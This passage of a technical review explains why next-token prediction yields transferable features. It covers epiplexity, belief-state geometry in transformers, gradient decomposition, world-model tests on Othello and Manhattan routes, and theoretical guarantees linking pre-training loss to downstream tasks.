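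Deep networks can do something similar, which is why Alain and Bengio's probes made fewer errors at later layers of an image classifier. Accuracy also depends on the family of probes used. In the speech experiments, a probe with one hidden layer raised accuracy on the same features from 64.6% to 72.5%.

Pre-training with a linear softmax head favors features with high V-information about the training label, where V is the family of such heads. For a given encoder f, the lowest loss that such a head can reach is H_V(Y|f(X)). The uncertainty without an input doesn't depend on the encoder, so lowering this loss raises the V-information. This applies only to the label being predicted, and doesn't explain why other properties also become linearly readable.

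V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for simple families of predictors, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. But researchers have to specify the task and the family in advance. V-information can measure whether features are useful for a known task, but it doesn't explain why training on a different task produced them.

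### Measuring how much there is to learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, drop the need to name a task. They measure how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from a dataset. Take a dataset X and a time limit T, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to X, and generate samples, within that time. Choose the program P* that minimises

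|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The remaining cost of the data is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which counts whatever looks random to a learner with that much time.

A repetitive string has little entropy and little epiplexity, the structure that an efficient learner can extract. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can assign every outcome the same probability. For an efficient learner, the same is true of the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. A short program and a short secret seed produced that output, but no efficient learner can find the pattern.

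Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and describe each network by its training run. As the previous section explained, a training script plus the losses added up during training is enough to encode both the training data and the final network. To isolate the network, they subtract what the data would cost under the final network:

S ≈ Σ [log 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(zᵢ)].

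Here Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on example zᵢ, and P_M is the final network. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits to 4 bits over 1,000 examples, the estimate is 3,000 bits. If the loss never falls, or falls to 4 bits almost immediately, the estimate is close to zero.

The subtraction is a heuristic, because both terms are upper limits on the true lengths. A more rigorous method trains a student network on text or other samples that a teacher network generates, and adds up the KL divergence between the two at each step. *Requential Coding* (2026) introduces this method and reports that it takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training when teacher and student have the same architecture. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets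 similarly.

### Three paradoxes

Epiplexity is meant to resolve three conflicts between classical information theory and what happens in machine learning. One is that deterministic processing can't create information in the classical theory, yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, starts from the rules of chess and ends up with megabytes of learned strategy. Finzi and colleagues studied a simpler case using cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, the loss quickly reached its floor. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had maximal entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was high. The three programs were nearly the same length and ran for the same number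 of steps, but they produced very different amounts of learnable structure.

Classical theory also implies that the order of the data doesn't matter, since H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y), but order can matter a great deal for a learner with limited time. The team trained transformers on chess games with either the moves or the final board first. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the board is hard. With enough computation, the board-first format gave a higher final loss and higher epiplexity.

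They then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model from each format on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The models did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first model was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. So the model with the worse pre-training loss had features at least as useful for both tasks. This fits the theory, but there is a simpler explanation for part of the gain. In the evaluation task, the model is given a board and must make a prediction, which the board-first model had already been trained to do. A fairer test would vary the epiplexity without making one format resemble the downstream task more closely.

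The remaining paradox is the idea that a model trained to match its data can't learn anything beyond the process that generated them. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit before writing, but someone predicting the name has to infer it from the clues. In a similar experiment, a generator drew sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities, and the model received the table with some parts hidden. To predict well, the model had to use the visible parts and also estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far, which the generator never has to do. The models reached the loss that requires both skills, and epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

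More computing power doesn't always mean more structure. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose with computation and then fell abruptly, probably because the models could then simulate the rule step by step instead of learning shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data.

### Text, images and the limits of the measure

Pre-training on text tends to help with a wider range of tasks than pre-training on images, possibly because text has more epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values.

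For larger datasets, they combined the loss-curve estimate with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how loss falls with more data and larger models. For a dataset of D tokens and unlimited computation, the epiplexity approaches

S = (β/(1−β)) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

The constants β and D₀ describe how fast the loss falls with more data. A smaller β means the loss falls more slowly but for longer and, for large datasets, that there is more structure. With the paper's constants, a trillion tokens of text give about 90 billion bits of structure, roughly 3% of the text's total information. A trillion tokens of raw 32-by-32 images give about 5 billion bits, roughly 0.15% of the images' total information.

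The gap depends partly on how the images are split into tokens. The same formula gives about 14 billion bits when a learned code represents patches instead of single pixels. Text and images also differ in many other ways, so the ranking is consistent with the theory but can't show that epiplexity causes the difference in transfer. Somewhat more direct evidence comes from training 1.3-billion-parameter language models on different mixtures of the same text collection. A method that favoured sources on which the loss was falling fastest gave higher epiplexity and better average results on seven downstream tasks, though this is a single comparison of two methods.

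Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, but doesn't guarantee that the structure is relevant to a particular task. For example, when a network slowly memorises a phone book of random numbers, its loss falls as it stores each entry. The loss-curve estimate therefore counts the entries as structure, even though they are useful only for looking up those numbers.

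## What must a next-token predictor represent, and why does it represent more?

To predict each token as well as possible while reading a sequence only once, a predictor must retain all the information that helps predict any later token, not just the next one. This could explain why a loss that scores one token at a time produces features with wider uses. It also allows a sharper test than epiplexity, which measures how much structure a network has learned but not which structure. When researchers generate the data themselves, they can calculate what an ideal predictor would retain and look for it in a trained network.

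### Belief states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a simple source of sequences. It has a set of internal states, and at every step it emits a token and moves to a new state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees the tokens but never the states. For each token x, the matrix T(x) lists the probability of emitting x while moving from any given state to any other. The belief state η is the row of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the states after seeing the sequence so far. When another token x arrives, the new belief state is

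η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1),

where 1 is a column of ones. The product ηT(x) weights each possible move by how likely the observer thought its starting state was. Its entries add up to ηT(x)1, the probability the observer gave to x, and dividing by this total makes the new beliefs sum to one.

The Zero-One-Random process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip. Its states are S₀, S₁ and S_R, named for what comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a belief of 1/3 in each. Suppose the first token is a 1. If the process was in S₁, it was certain to emit a 1 and is now in S_R. If it was in S_R, it emitted a 1 with probability 1/2 and is now in S₀. Multiplying each of these probabilities by the initial belief of 1/3 gives 1/3 and 1/6. Dividing by their total, 1/2, gives a belief of 2/3 in S_R and 1/3 in S₀. If a 0 follows, the same calculation gives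 1/2 in S₀ and 1/2 in S₁.

| Tokens seen | Belief in (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that another 0 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

A predictor that treated these three cases alike would predict the next token just as well, but the one after it much worse. Predicting the process therefore requires more distinctions than generating it. The process has three states, but an observer needs seven belief states, including the three in which it is certain of the state.

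Belief states matter for transfer because a downstream label may depend on the sequence only through the hidden state. In that case, the label's probability is the average of its probabilities in each hidden state, weighted by the belief state η. This average is linear in η, so if a network represents η linearly, a linear readout can make the best possible prediction of the label. Proofs about downstream error are needed to establish how much of this holds for an imperfect predictor.

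### Belief states in trained transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers with four layers and 64 activations per position. They trained each transformer to predict the next token in an HMM's output, calculated the correct belief state for every input, and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the belief states.

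One of their sources, called Mess3, has three states and three tokens. A belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The belief states form a fractal in this triangle, a pattern with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales. The regression found a two-dimensional subspace of the 64 final-layer activations in which the inputs formed nearly the same fractal.

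Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so the team ran controls. They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, and the fractal appeared in the other 80% with about the same error. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. They also repeated the analysis during training, and the fractal emerged gradually as the loss fell.

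Mess3 alone can't show that a transformer stores more than its next-token prediction. With the transition probabilities in the paper, the probability of each of the three tokens is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in the corresponding state. Anyone with the correct next-token probabilities can therefore work out the belief state.

The Random-Random-XOR process is a better test. It emits two random bits and then their XOR. Suppose an observer knows that a new cycle has started and sees its first bit. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that bit was, but the token after it depends on both bits. The process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the transformer's representations of each pair of belief states. The distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation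 in these distances, while the distances between the next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

The team couldn't find this geometry in any single layer, including the final one, but found it when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. Its absence from the final layer fits the theory, because that layer only has to produce the next token's probabilities and can drop everything else. This may also partly explain why middle layers of language models did better on the text tasks of Skean and colleagues and of Odonnat and colleagues.

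A theorem supports these results for recurrent networks, which carry a single summary of the past from token to token. Such a network can't recover a distinction that the summary drops, so optimal next-token prediction requires the summary to hold everything relevant to the whole future. For transformers, the same claim is only a hypothesis, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens through attention and could recompute what it needs. Optimal prediction also doesn't require belief states to be represented linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the Random-Random-XOR process perfectly without representing the process's belief states linearly. They also didn't test whether their trained transformers use the belief states to make predictions.

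### How a transformer builds its beliefs

Bayes' rule works through a sequence in order, since each belief state depends on the one before. Attention instead processes all earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer handles this mismatch on Mess3 data. After the attention step, its activations form a fractal, but not the fractal of belief states. They match the formula

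π + Σ [(belief about the current state given only the token at position s) − π], summing over all positions s so far,

where π is the belief before any token arrives. Each token shifts the initial belief without regard to the others. The feedforward network then bends this sum into a close match to the correct belief state. The formula also predicts how much attention each token gets. In one version of Mess3, the weight should fall by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, and it did.

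Text has many hidden variables at once, and a single belief state covering every combination of them would be enormous. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this problem by merging the outputs of five parallel processes, each with three hidden states, into one token from a set of 432. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, about 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, and the processes occupied roughly perpendicular subspaces. Transformers with 480 activations per position, enough for the 242-dimensional solution, also tracked the processes separately.

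The team then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the different processes become correlated, and tracking them separately makes predictions worse. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With heavy noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. Because the loss alone doesn't favour separate tracking here, the result is evidence of an implicit bias towards it. It isn't evidence that networks store more than the next prediction needs, because each belief state in these processes matches exactly one prediction of that process's next output.

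### Belief states in text

Belief states are hard to test in ordinary text because nobody knows the true hidden states behind it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known hidden variable. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote about 102 million tokens, Jerpelea nudged its activations at every token in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone.

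An ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities could identify the active direction 76% of the time. A linear probe on the new transformer was right 58% of the time, and it explained about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49). Much of that R² doesn't depend on the transformer having learned the ring. When Jerpelea trained another transformer on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, a probe on it still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original text. The difference of 0.08 is the best estimate of what the transformer gained by learning how the hidden variable moves. The difference disappeared in the part of each document before the first move, as the theory predicts.

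In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped these directions and selected 13 groups whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. If a point in such a shape represents beliefs about several states, its full position should predict the next token better than any single direction does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test in at least one of two sets of contexts, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

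Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The group that responded best to direct manipulation seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. But the group's full position gave better predictions only near the corners of the shape, where one state dominates, and not in the interior, where a belief state should matter most. The case for belief states is therefore strong for small artificial processes but much weaker for large language models.

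### Where the training signal comes from

The theory describes what a perfect predictor would store, but gradient descent only follows the slope of the current loss. If the next token doesn't depend on a feature, the signal for learning that feature has to come from somewhere other than the loss on that token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces the signal by splitting the gradient into three parts.

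Pick a position i and a layer, and let r be the residual-stream vector there. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Now recalculate the gradient of Lⱼ while treating r as a constant, so that no signal can flow back through it, and write the result as ∇Lⱼ*. The three parts are:

- **Direct learning**, ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*. This signal passes through r and comes from the prediction made at the same position.
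- **Pre-caching**, Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*) over all other positions j. This signal also passes through r, but it comes from later positions that read r through attention.
- **Circuit sharing**, Σ ∇Lⱼ* over all positions j. This signal never passes through r. It still affects r, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

The starred terms cancel in the sum, which leaves Σ ∇Lⱼ, the full gradient. The split is therefore exact for any position and layer.

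The Random-Random-XOR process illustrates all three. At the first random bit, direct learning gives no reason to represent the bit, because the next token is random regardless of the bit's value. At the second bit, the transformer needs the first bit to predict the XOR, so part of the gradient of that prediction's loss flows back through attention to the first bit's vector, which is pre-caching. The weights that compute an XOR at the second bit also run at every other position, so circuit sharing can produce XORs of neighbouring bits even where no prediction depends on them.

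Rofin and colleagues tested these routes on two artificial tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In the Majority task, the first ten tokens are random and the next ten repeat the most frequent of them. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help prediction until the second half begins. In the Conditioned Majority task, the second half repeats the token that most often came right after an "A" in the first half. A transformer can solve this with one attention layer that marks each token following an "A" and a next layer that counts the marked tokens. The marks also don't help prediction during the first half.

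The team then blocked the two routes, separately and together. They removed pre-caching by stopping gradients from flowing between positions, a method called myopic training, and removed circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two halves of the sequence. Linear probes in the first half did worst when both routes were blocked, and restoring either one improved them. Without pre-caching, no transformer learned the Conditioned Majority task, because no gradient trained the first layer to compute information that only a later position would use.

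### Othello

The board game Othello is a popular test of whether a network learns the state behind its data. Players place pieces on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's pieces. A transformer trained to predict moves receives only the list of squares played so far, but the legal moves depend on the whole position. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues showed that probes could recover the board position from such a transformer's activations.

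Rofin and colleagues trained their own version on about five million games of random legal moves. They counted an occupied square as useful at a given moment if changing the colour of its piece would change which moves are legal next. Linear probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

To find out why, the team retrained the transformer from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its value in the finished network, then added up the results over training. If a part's total is positive, it helped to build the feature.

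| Part of the gradient | Useful squares (95% interval) | Useless squares (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, direct learning made no clear difference, and most of the signal came from circuit sharing. This is probably because a square that doesn't matter on one move will matter on others, and the same weights represent it every time. The measurements cover only one network, 16 central squares and every fourth move, so the exact sizes may not hold elsewhere.

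Language models depend on pre-caching more for some features than for others. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories, with and without pre-caching. Removing it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked almost as well. Those features help predict the very next word, so the model can learn them without pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that recorded how far through the story a token was.

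Pre-caching is also distinct from planning. Probes can sometimes predict tokens several steps ahead from a language model's activations. In Gemma 2, the features that most affected later predictions, relative to the immediate one, contributed less to such probes than other features did. The probes seem to work mainly because neighbouring tokens depend on similar features.

### When training misses the feature it needs

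A network trained to low loss can still fail at a simple task because it lacks a feature the task requires. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, constructed a task on which this happens. A graph has a central node with d separate paths leading out of it. The input lists the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The network has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The node labels change from graph to graph, so it can't memorise the routes.

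The easiest solution is to start at the goal and trace the connections back to the centre, since only one route leads there. Transformers trained on 200,000 examples fitted them perfectly, but on new graphs they found the right path only about one time in d, the same rate as picking a path at random. A network based on Mamba, a different architecture, failed in the same way.

The problem arises because training supplies the correct earlier nodes as input. When the network predicts the third node of the path, it already has the second, so it only has to look up the connection that leads on from there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The cheat works for every node except the first one after the centre, so the loss on that node is soon the only signal left for learning to trace the path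 backwards.

That signal gives almost no guidance. Suppose tracing the path takes l steps and the network could use any of c operations at each step. Only one of the cˡ combinations gives the right first node, and a combination with one wrong step does no better than one with every step wrong. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, learning from the first node alone takes time that grows exponentially with l.

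Several checks support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed the path from that node to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Networks trained to write the path in reverse, starting at the goal, solved the task. Hiding the correct answer during training, so that the networks had to predict the whole path from the graph, also worked on some of the easier graphs. On most graphs, though, the task became so hard that the networks couldn't fit even the training data.

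These results show that a feature can be necessary for prediction and easy to compute, and still not emerge. They are consistent with the theory of belief states, because a perfect predictor would get the first node right on new graphs too. The gradient split doesn't predict the failure. Direct learning provides a signal at the first node, but that isn't enough if no small change to the weights reduces the loss on new graphs. Pre-caching helps little, because later positions can use the cheat.

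### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

A model can also predict almost perfectly while representing the source poorly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model recovers such a world if the sequences it can generate from every point are exactly the ones the rules allow. They prove that this happens if and only if the model always gives positive probability to every valid next token and zero to every invalid one.

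A model can predict valid moves almost all the time without representing the board. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which the players continue until every column is full. A model that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions. Most positions allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves they allow much later in the game.

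Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that should distinguish those states. They applied both tests to transformers trained on directions for driving through Manhattan and to two of Li and colleagues' Othello transformers, one trained on tournament games and one on synthetic games. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's moves with other valid ones.

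| Training data | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes or games with 1% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 69% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 50% | 100% | at least 99% |
| Othello, tournament games | 0% | 27% | 66% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 98% | 100% | 99% |

A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it consistently. The Manhattan transformers chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could find the current intersection in 91% of cases for the model trained on shortest routes and in 99% for the one trained on random routes. Both models therefore pass the usual tests for tracking location. But a street map reconstructed from the random-route model's directions contained impossible streets and flyovers.

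### What the gradient split explains about Othello

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to transfer. They repeatedly trained a pre-trained model on small artificial datasets whose labels depend on the state of the world, and checked whether it generalized consistently with those states. As Rofin and colleagues describe the Othello result, the model tended to group boards by their legal next moves and did poorly on different boards with the same legal moves.

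The gradient split explains this well. Boards with the same legal moves tend to differ in squares that don't currently matter, and those squares get little or no signal from direct learning. Pre-caching and circuit sharing still provide some signal, so probes can recover these squares better than chance but less well than the others. A downstream task that depends on these squares would start from weaker features.

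The three routes for the gradient don't explain why the transformer trained on tournament games did so much worse than the one trained on synthetic games, since the routes and the rules are the same in both. If anything, direct learning should reach more squares in tournament games, because predicting an expert's move depends on more of the board than working out which moves are legal. Nobody has checked this, because Rofin and colleagues measured the split between the routes only on random games.

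The variety of the training data is a more likely cause. Experts reach a narrow range of positions, which a network may be able to handle with shortcuts that fail elsewhere. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves, the tournament model completed only 5% of its games without an illegal move, while the synthetic one completed 97%. The Manhattan results also support this explanation, although the random-route dataset was much larger, with 91 million sequences against 2.9 million. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because a third model, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, scored only 5% on the compression test.

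The low compression scores are also a different kind of failure from a missing feature. A model fails the compression test when it treats two routes to the same place, with the same destination ahead, as if they led to different places. The gradient split can show how a network comes to represent something the next token doesn't need, but not why it lets differences between past routes affect its predictions when no future turn depends on them. The loss penalises this only when the resulting predictions are wrong, which almost never happens on familiar routes.

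## What does a low prediction loss guarantee for other tasks?

A low prediction loss guarantees that a network's output probabilities are close to the true ones, so the network can also handle any task that can be solved by a simple function of those probabilities. A similar guarantee for the encoder's features requires further assumptions. The main theorems here ignore the network's architecture and training and assume only that its loss is at or near the minimum. The Manhattan transformers predicted almost perfectly but had an incoherent map, which is a good reason to check exactly what such theorems guarantee.

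### Tasks that next-word probabilities can solve

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, start from the idea that many classification tasks are sentence completion in disguise. To judge whether a film review is positive, one could compare the probabilities that ":)" and ":(" come next. It works better to add "This movie is" to the review and compare words such as "good" and "boring". Either way, the score is a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities p*:

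score(x) = Σ v(w) p*(w|x), summing over all words w.

A task is natural if a sum like this solves it. More precisely, a task with labels y = ±1 is (τ, B)-natural if some weights v, each at most B in absolute value, give an average loss of at most τ. The loss can be the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), which is zero when the score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

Suppose that "good" and "boring" have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 after a positive review, and 0.03 and 0.08 after a negative one. With weights of 20 and −20, the scores are 1.6 and −1, so the hinge loss is zero and the task is (0, 20)-natural. Without the added words, the probabilities of the two emoticons might differ by only 0.001, so the weights would have to be 1,000.

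Now replace p* with the probabilities p of a model whose loss is ε above the minimum, and keep the same weights.

1. The hinge loss changes by no more than the score does, so the extra loss on a text is at most |Σ v(w)(p(w|x) − p*(w|x))|.
2. No weight is larger than B, so this is at most B times the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Pinsker's inequality says that this sum is at most √(2·KL), where KL is the KL divergence from p* to p for that text.
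3. Over the whole pre-training corpus, the KL divergence averages ε. If the downstream texts make up a fraction γ of the corpus, and in the worst case all the error falls on them, it averages ε/γ there.

Together these steps give

downstream loss ≤ τ + B√(2ε/γ).

The square root appears because the KL divergence grows with the square of small errors in probability. On a fair coin, a model that gives heads a 51% chance has an expected loss about 0.0002 nats above the minimum, and one that gives heads a 60% chance has an expected loss about 0.02 nats above it. The second error is ten times larger but adds a hundred times as much loss.

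The bound fits the familiar facts that lower loss tends to help and that a good prompt helps by making B smaller. But it is very loose. In the film example, even if γ is 1, ε must be below about 0.0000125 nats to guarantee an extra loss of at most 0.1. If reviews were a thousandth of the corpus, ε would have to be a thousand times smaller.

The bound also applies to the output probabilities, not to the encoder's features, f(x). The probabilities are not linear in f(x), although the logits are. To connect the bound to f(x), Saunshi and colleagues prove a similar one for the average of the token vectors g(w), weighted by the model's probabilities. They then show that this average is a linear function of f(x) if the logarithm of the softmax's denominator is a quadratic function of f(x). In GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the best linear function of f(x) left 18% to 39% of the average's squared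 size unexplained, depending on the texts.

They also trained linear classifiers on GPT-2's outputs and features to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews.

| Input to the linear classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy with an added prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Features f(x), 768 numbers | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Probability-weighted average of token vectors, 768 numbers | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| Probabilities of at most 30 relevant tokens | 82.6% | 85.4% |
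| Random mixtures of all the probabilities, 768 numbers | 67.5% | 76.4% |

At most 30 probabilities are enough for 82.6% accuracy, which is good evidence that the task is close to natural. But f(x) does better than the average that the theory covers, and Saunshi and colleagues say they can't explain why. A giant look-up table with the right probabilities would also satisfy the bound. A later experiment tests this possibility.

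### Hidden causes that a linear readout can recover

Saunshi and colleagues assume that a task is natural. In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, Wei, Xie and Ma (2021) derive a similar property from assumptions about how the data were generated. They assume that the text came from a hidden Markov model and that the downstream label depends on a linear function of the posterior probabilities of that model's starting state, given the text. They also assume that their network, which predicts each token from all the others, gives exactly the right probabilities.

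Let η be the belief about the hidden state at some position, given the other tokens. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the hidden states' token probabilities. The network's output at that position is then

p = Wη.

If the columns of W are linearly independent (no column is a weighted sum of the others), a linear map recovers η from p. Under mild conditions on the Markov chain, another linear map gives the belief about the starting state. A linear classifier on the output probabilities can therefore solve the task perfectly.

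The columns can't be independent if there are more hidden states than tokens. Even the Zero-One-Random process has this problem, with three states and two tokens. Language probably has the same problem on a much larger scale, as Wei and colleagues recognise.

There are two ways to weaken the condition. One is prompt tuning, which trains an extra vector placed in front of the input and leaves the network frozen. This vector can remove the influence of hidden states irrelevant to the task, so that only the columns for the relevant states need to be independent. In simulations with ten tokens and 4 to 30 hidden states, prompt tuning beat a plain linear classifier throughout, and helped most with more than ten states. The other way is to assume that some hidden variables, such as a sentence's subject or mood, stay fixed while the syntax changes. A classifier with attention can then use the positions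 that are most informative about those variables.

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, use similar algebra for a network that predicts one part of an input, X₂, from another part, X₁. They assume that the two parts are independent once the downstream label Y is known. A network that minimises squared error outputs the average of X₂ given X₁, which is

E[X₂|X₁] = Σ P(Y=y|X₁) · E[X₂|Y=y], summing over all labels y.

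Suppose a network sees a greyscale photograph and predicts its average colour, and the downstream task is to tell deserts, forests and seas apart. Let the average red, green and blue values be (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) for deserts, (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) for forests and (0.1, 0.3, 0.7) for seas. If a photograph has a 70% chance of showing a desert and a 30% chance of showing a sea, the best prediction is (0.59, 0.51, 0.49). No other mixture of the three averages gives this colour, so a linear readout can recover the probabilities from the prediction.

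The label probabilities are linear in the network's prediction, even though they might be a complicated function of the pixels. With k classes and n labelled examples, the probe's error above the best possible shrinks roughly as k/n, so a few examples per class may be enough. Lee and colleagues say that exact independence is rare in practice. For example, a building's front and sides both depend on its architectural style, so they aren't independent even when we know that the picture shows a building. Lee and colleagues therefore also prove a version with extra hidden variables and approximate independence, in which the error grows with the remaining dependence.

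### When optimal encoders must match

The guarantees from Wei and Lee and their colleagues apply to a network's predictions. To draw conclusions about its encoder, researchers use identifiability, the property that every optimal model has the same representation up to some class of transformations. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a short proof of identifiability for softmax models.

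Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that assign the same probabilities to every answer for every input. This is the case if both match the true probabilities exactly. For any two answers a and b, the softmax's denominator cancels:

log [p(a|x)/p(b|x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

The left side is the same for both models, so

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

If the representations have M dimensions, choose M pairs of answers. Put the differences g(a) − g(b) into the columns of a matrix L, and the corresponding differences for the other model into L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

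f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The same matrix A relates the two encoders on every input, so a linear probe on one can be rewritten as an equally accurate probe on the other.

The requirement that L and L′ are invertible is called the diversity condition, and it needs at least M + 1 answers. Language models usually have enough; the smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. A standard ResNet-50 image classifier doesn't have enough, because it has 2,048 dimensions and only 1,000 ImageNet classes. The one-bit and three-bit encoders from the start also fail the condition, since they have three dimensions and two answers, which is why they can make identical predictions even though no linear map turns the one-bit encoder's output into the three-bit encoder's.

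Identifiability shows that optimal encoders are equally useful to linear probes, but not that they are useful at all.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

To connect the features to properties people care about, researchers need to assume how those properties produce the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, make such assumptions for networks trained on labels. In their model, a latent vector z of length 1 describes each image, and each class c has a direction v_c. Each class's latent vectors cluster around v_c with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. A function then maps each latent vector to the pixels of an image, and different vectors always give different images.

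If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(c|z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z), summing over all classes c′.

This is a softmax model whose encoder outputs z itself. If a trained softmax network gives the same probabilities and the class directions are diverse enough, the argument above implies that its features are a linear function of z. The network has then recovered every latent factor, even though it was trained only to predict labels.

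In simulations with five latent dimensions and 100 classes, a linear map from the features explained 99.8% of the variance in the latent variables z. It explained 82.1% with 20 dimensions and 65.5% with very tight clusters. Both settings satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the shortfall comes from finite data or imperfect training.

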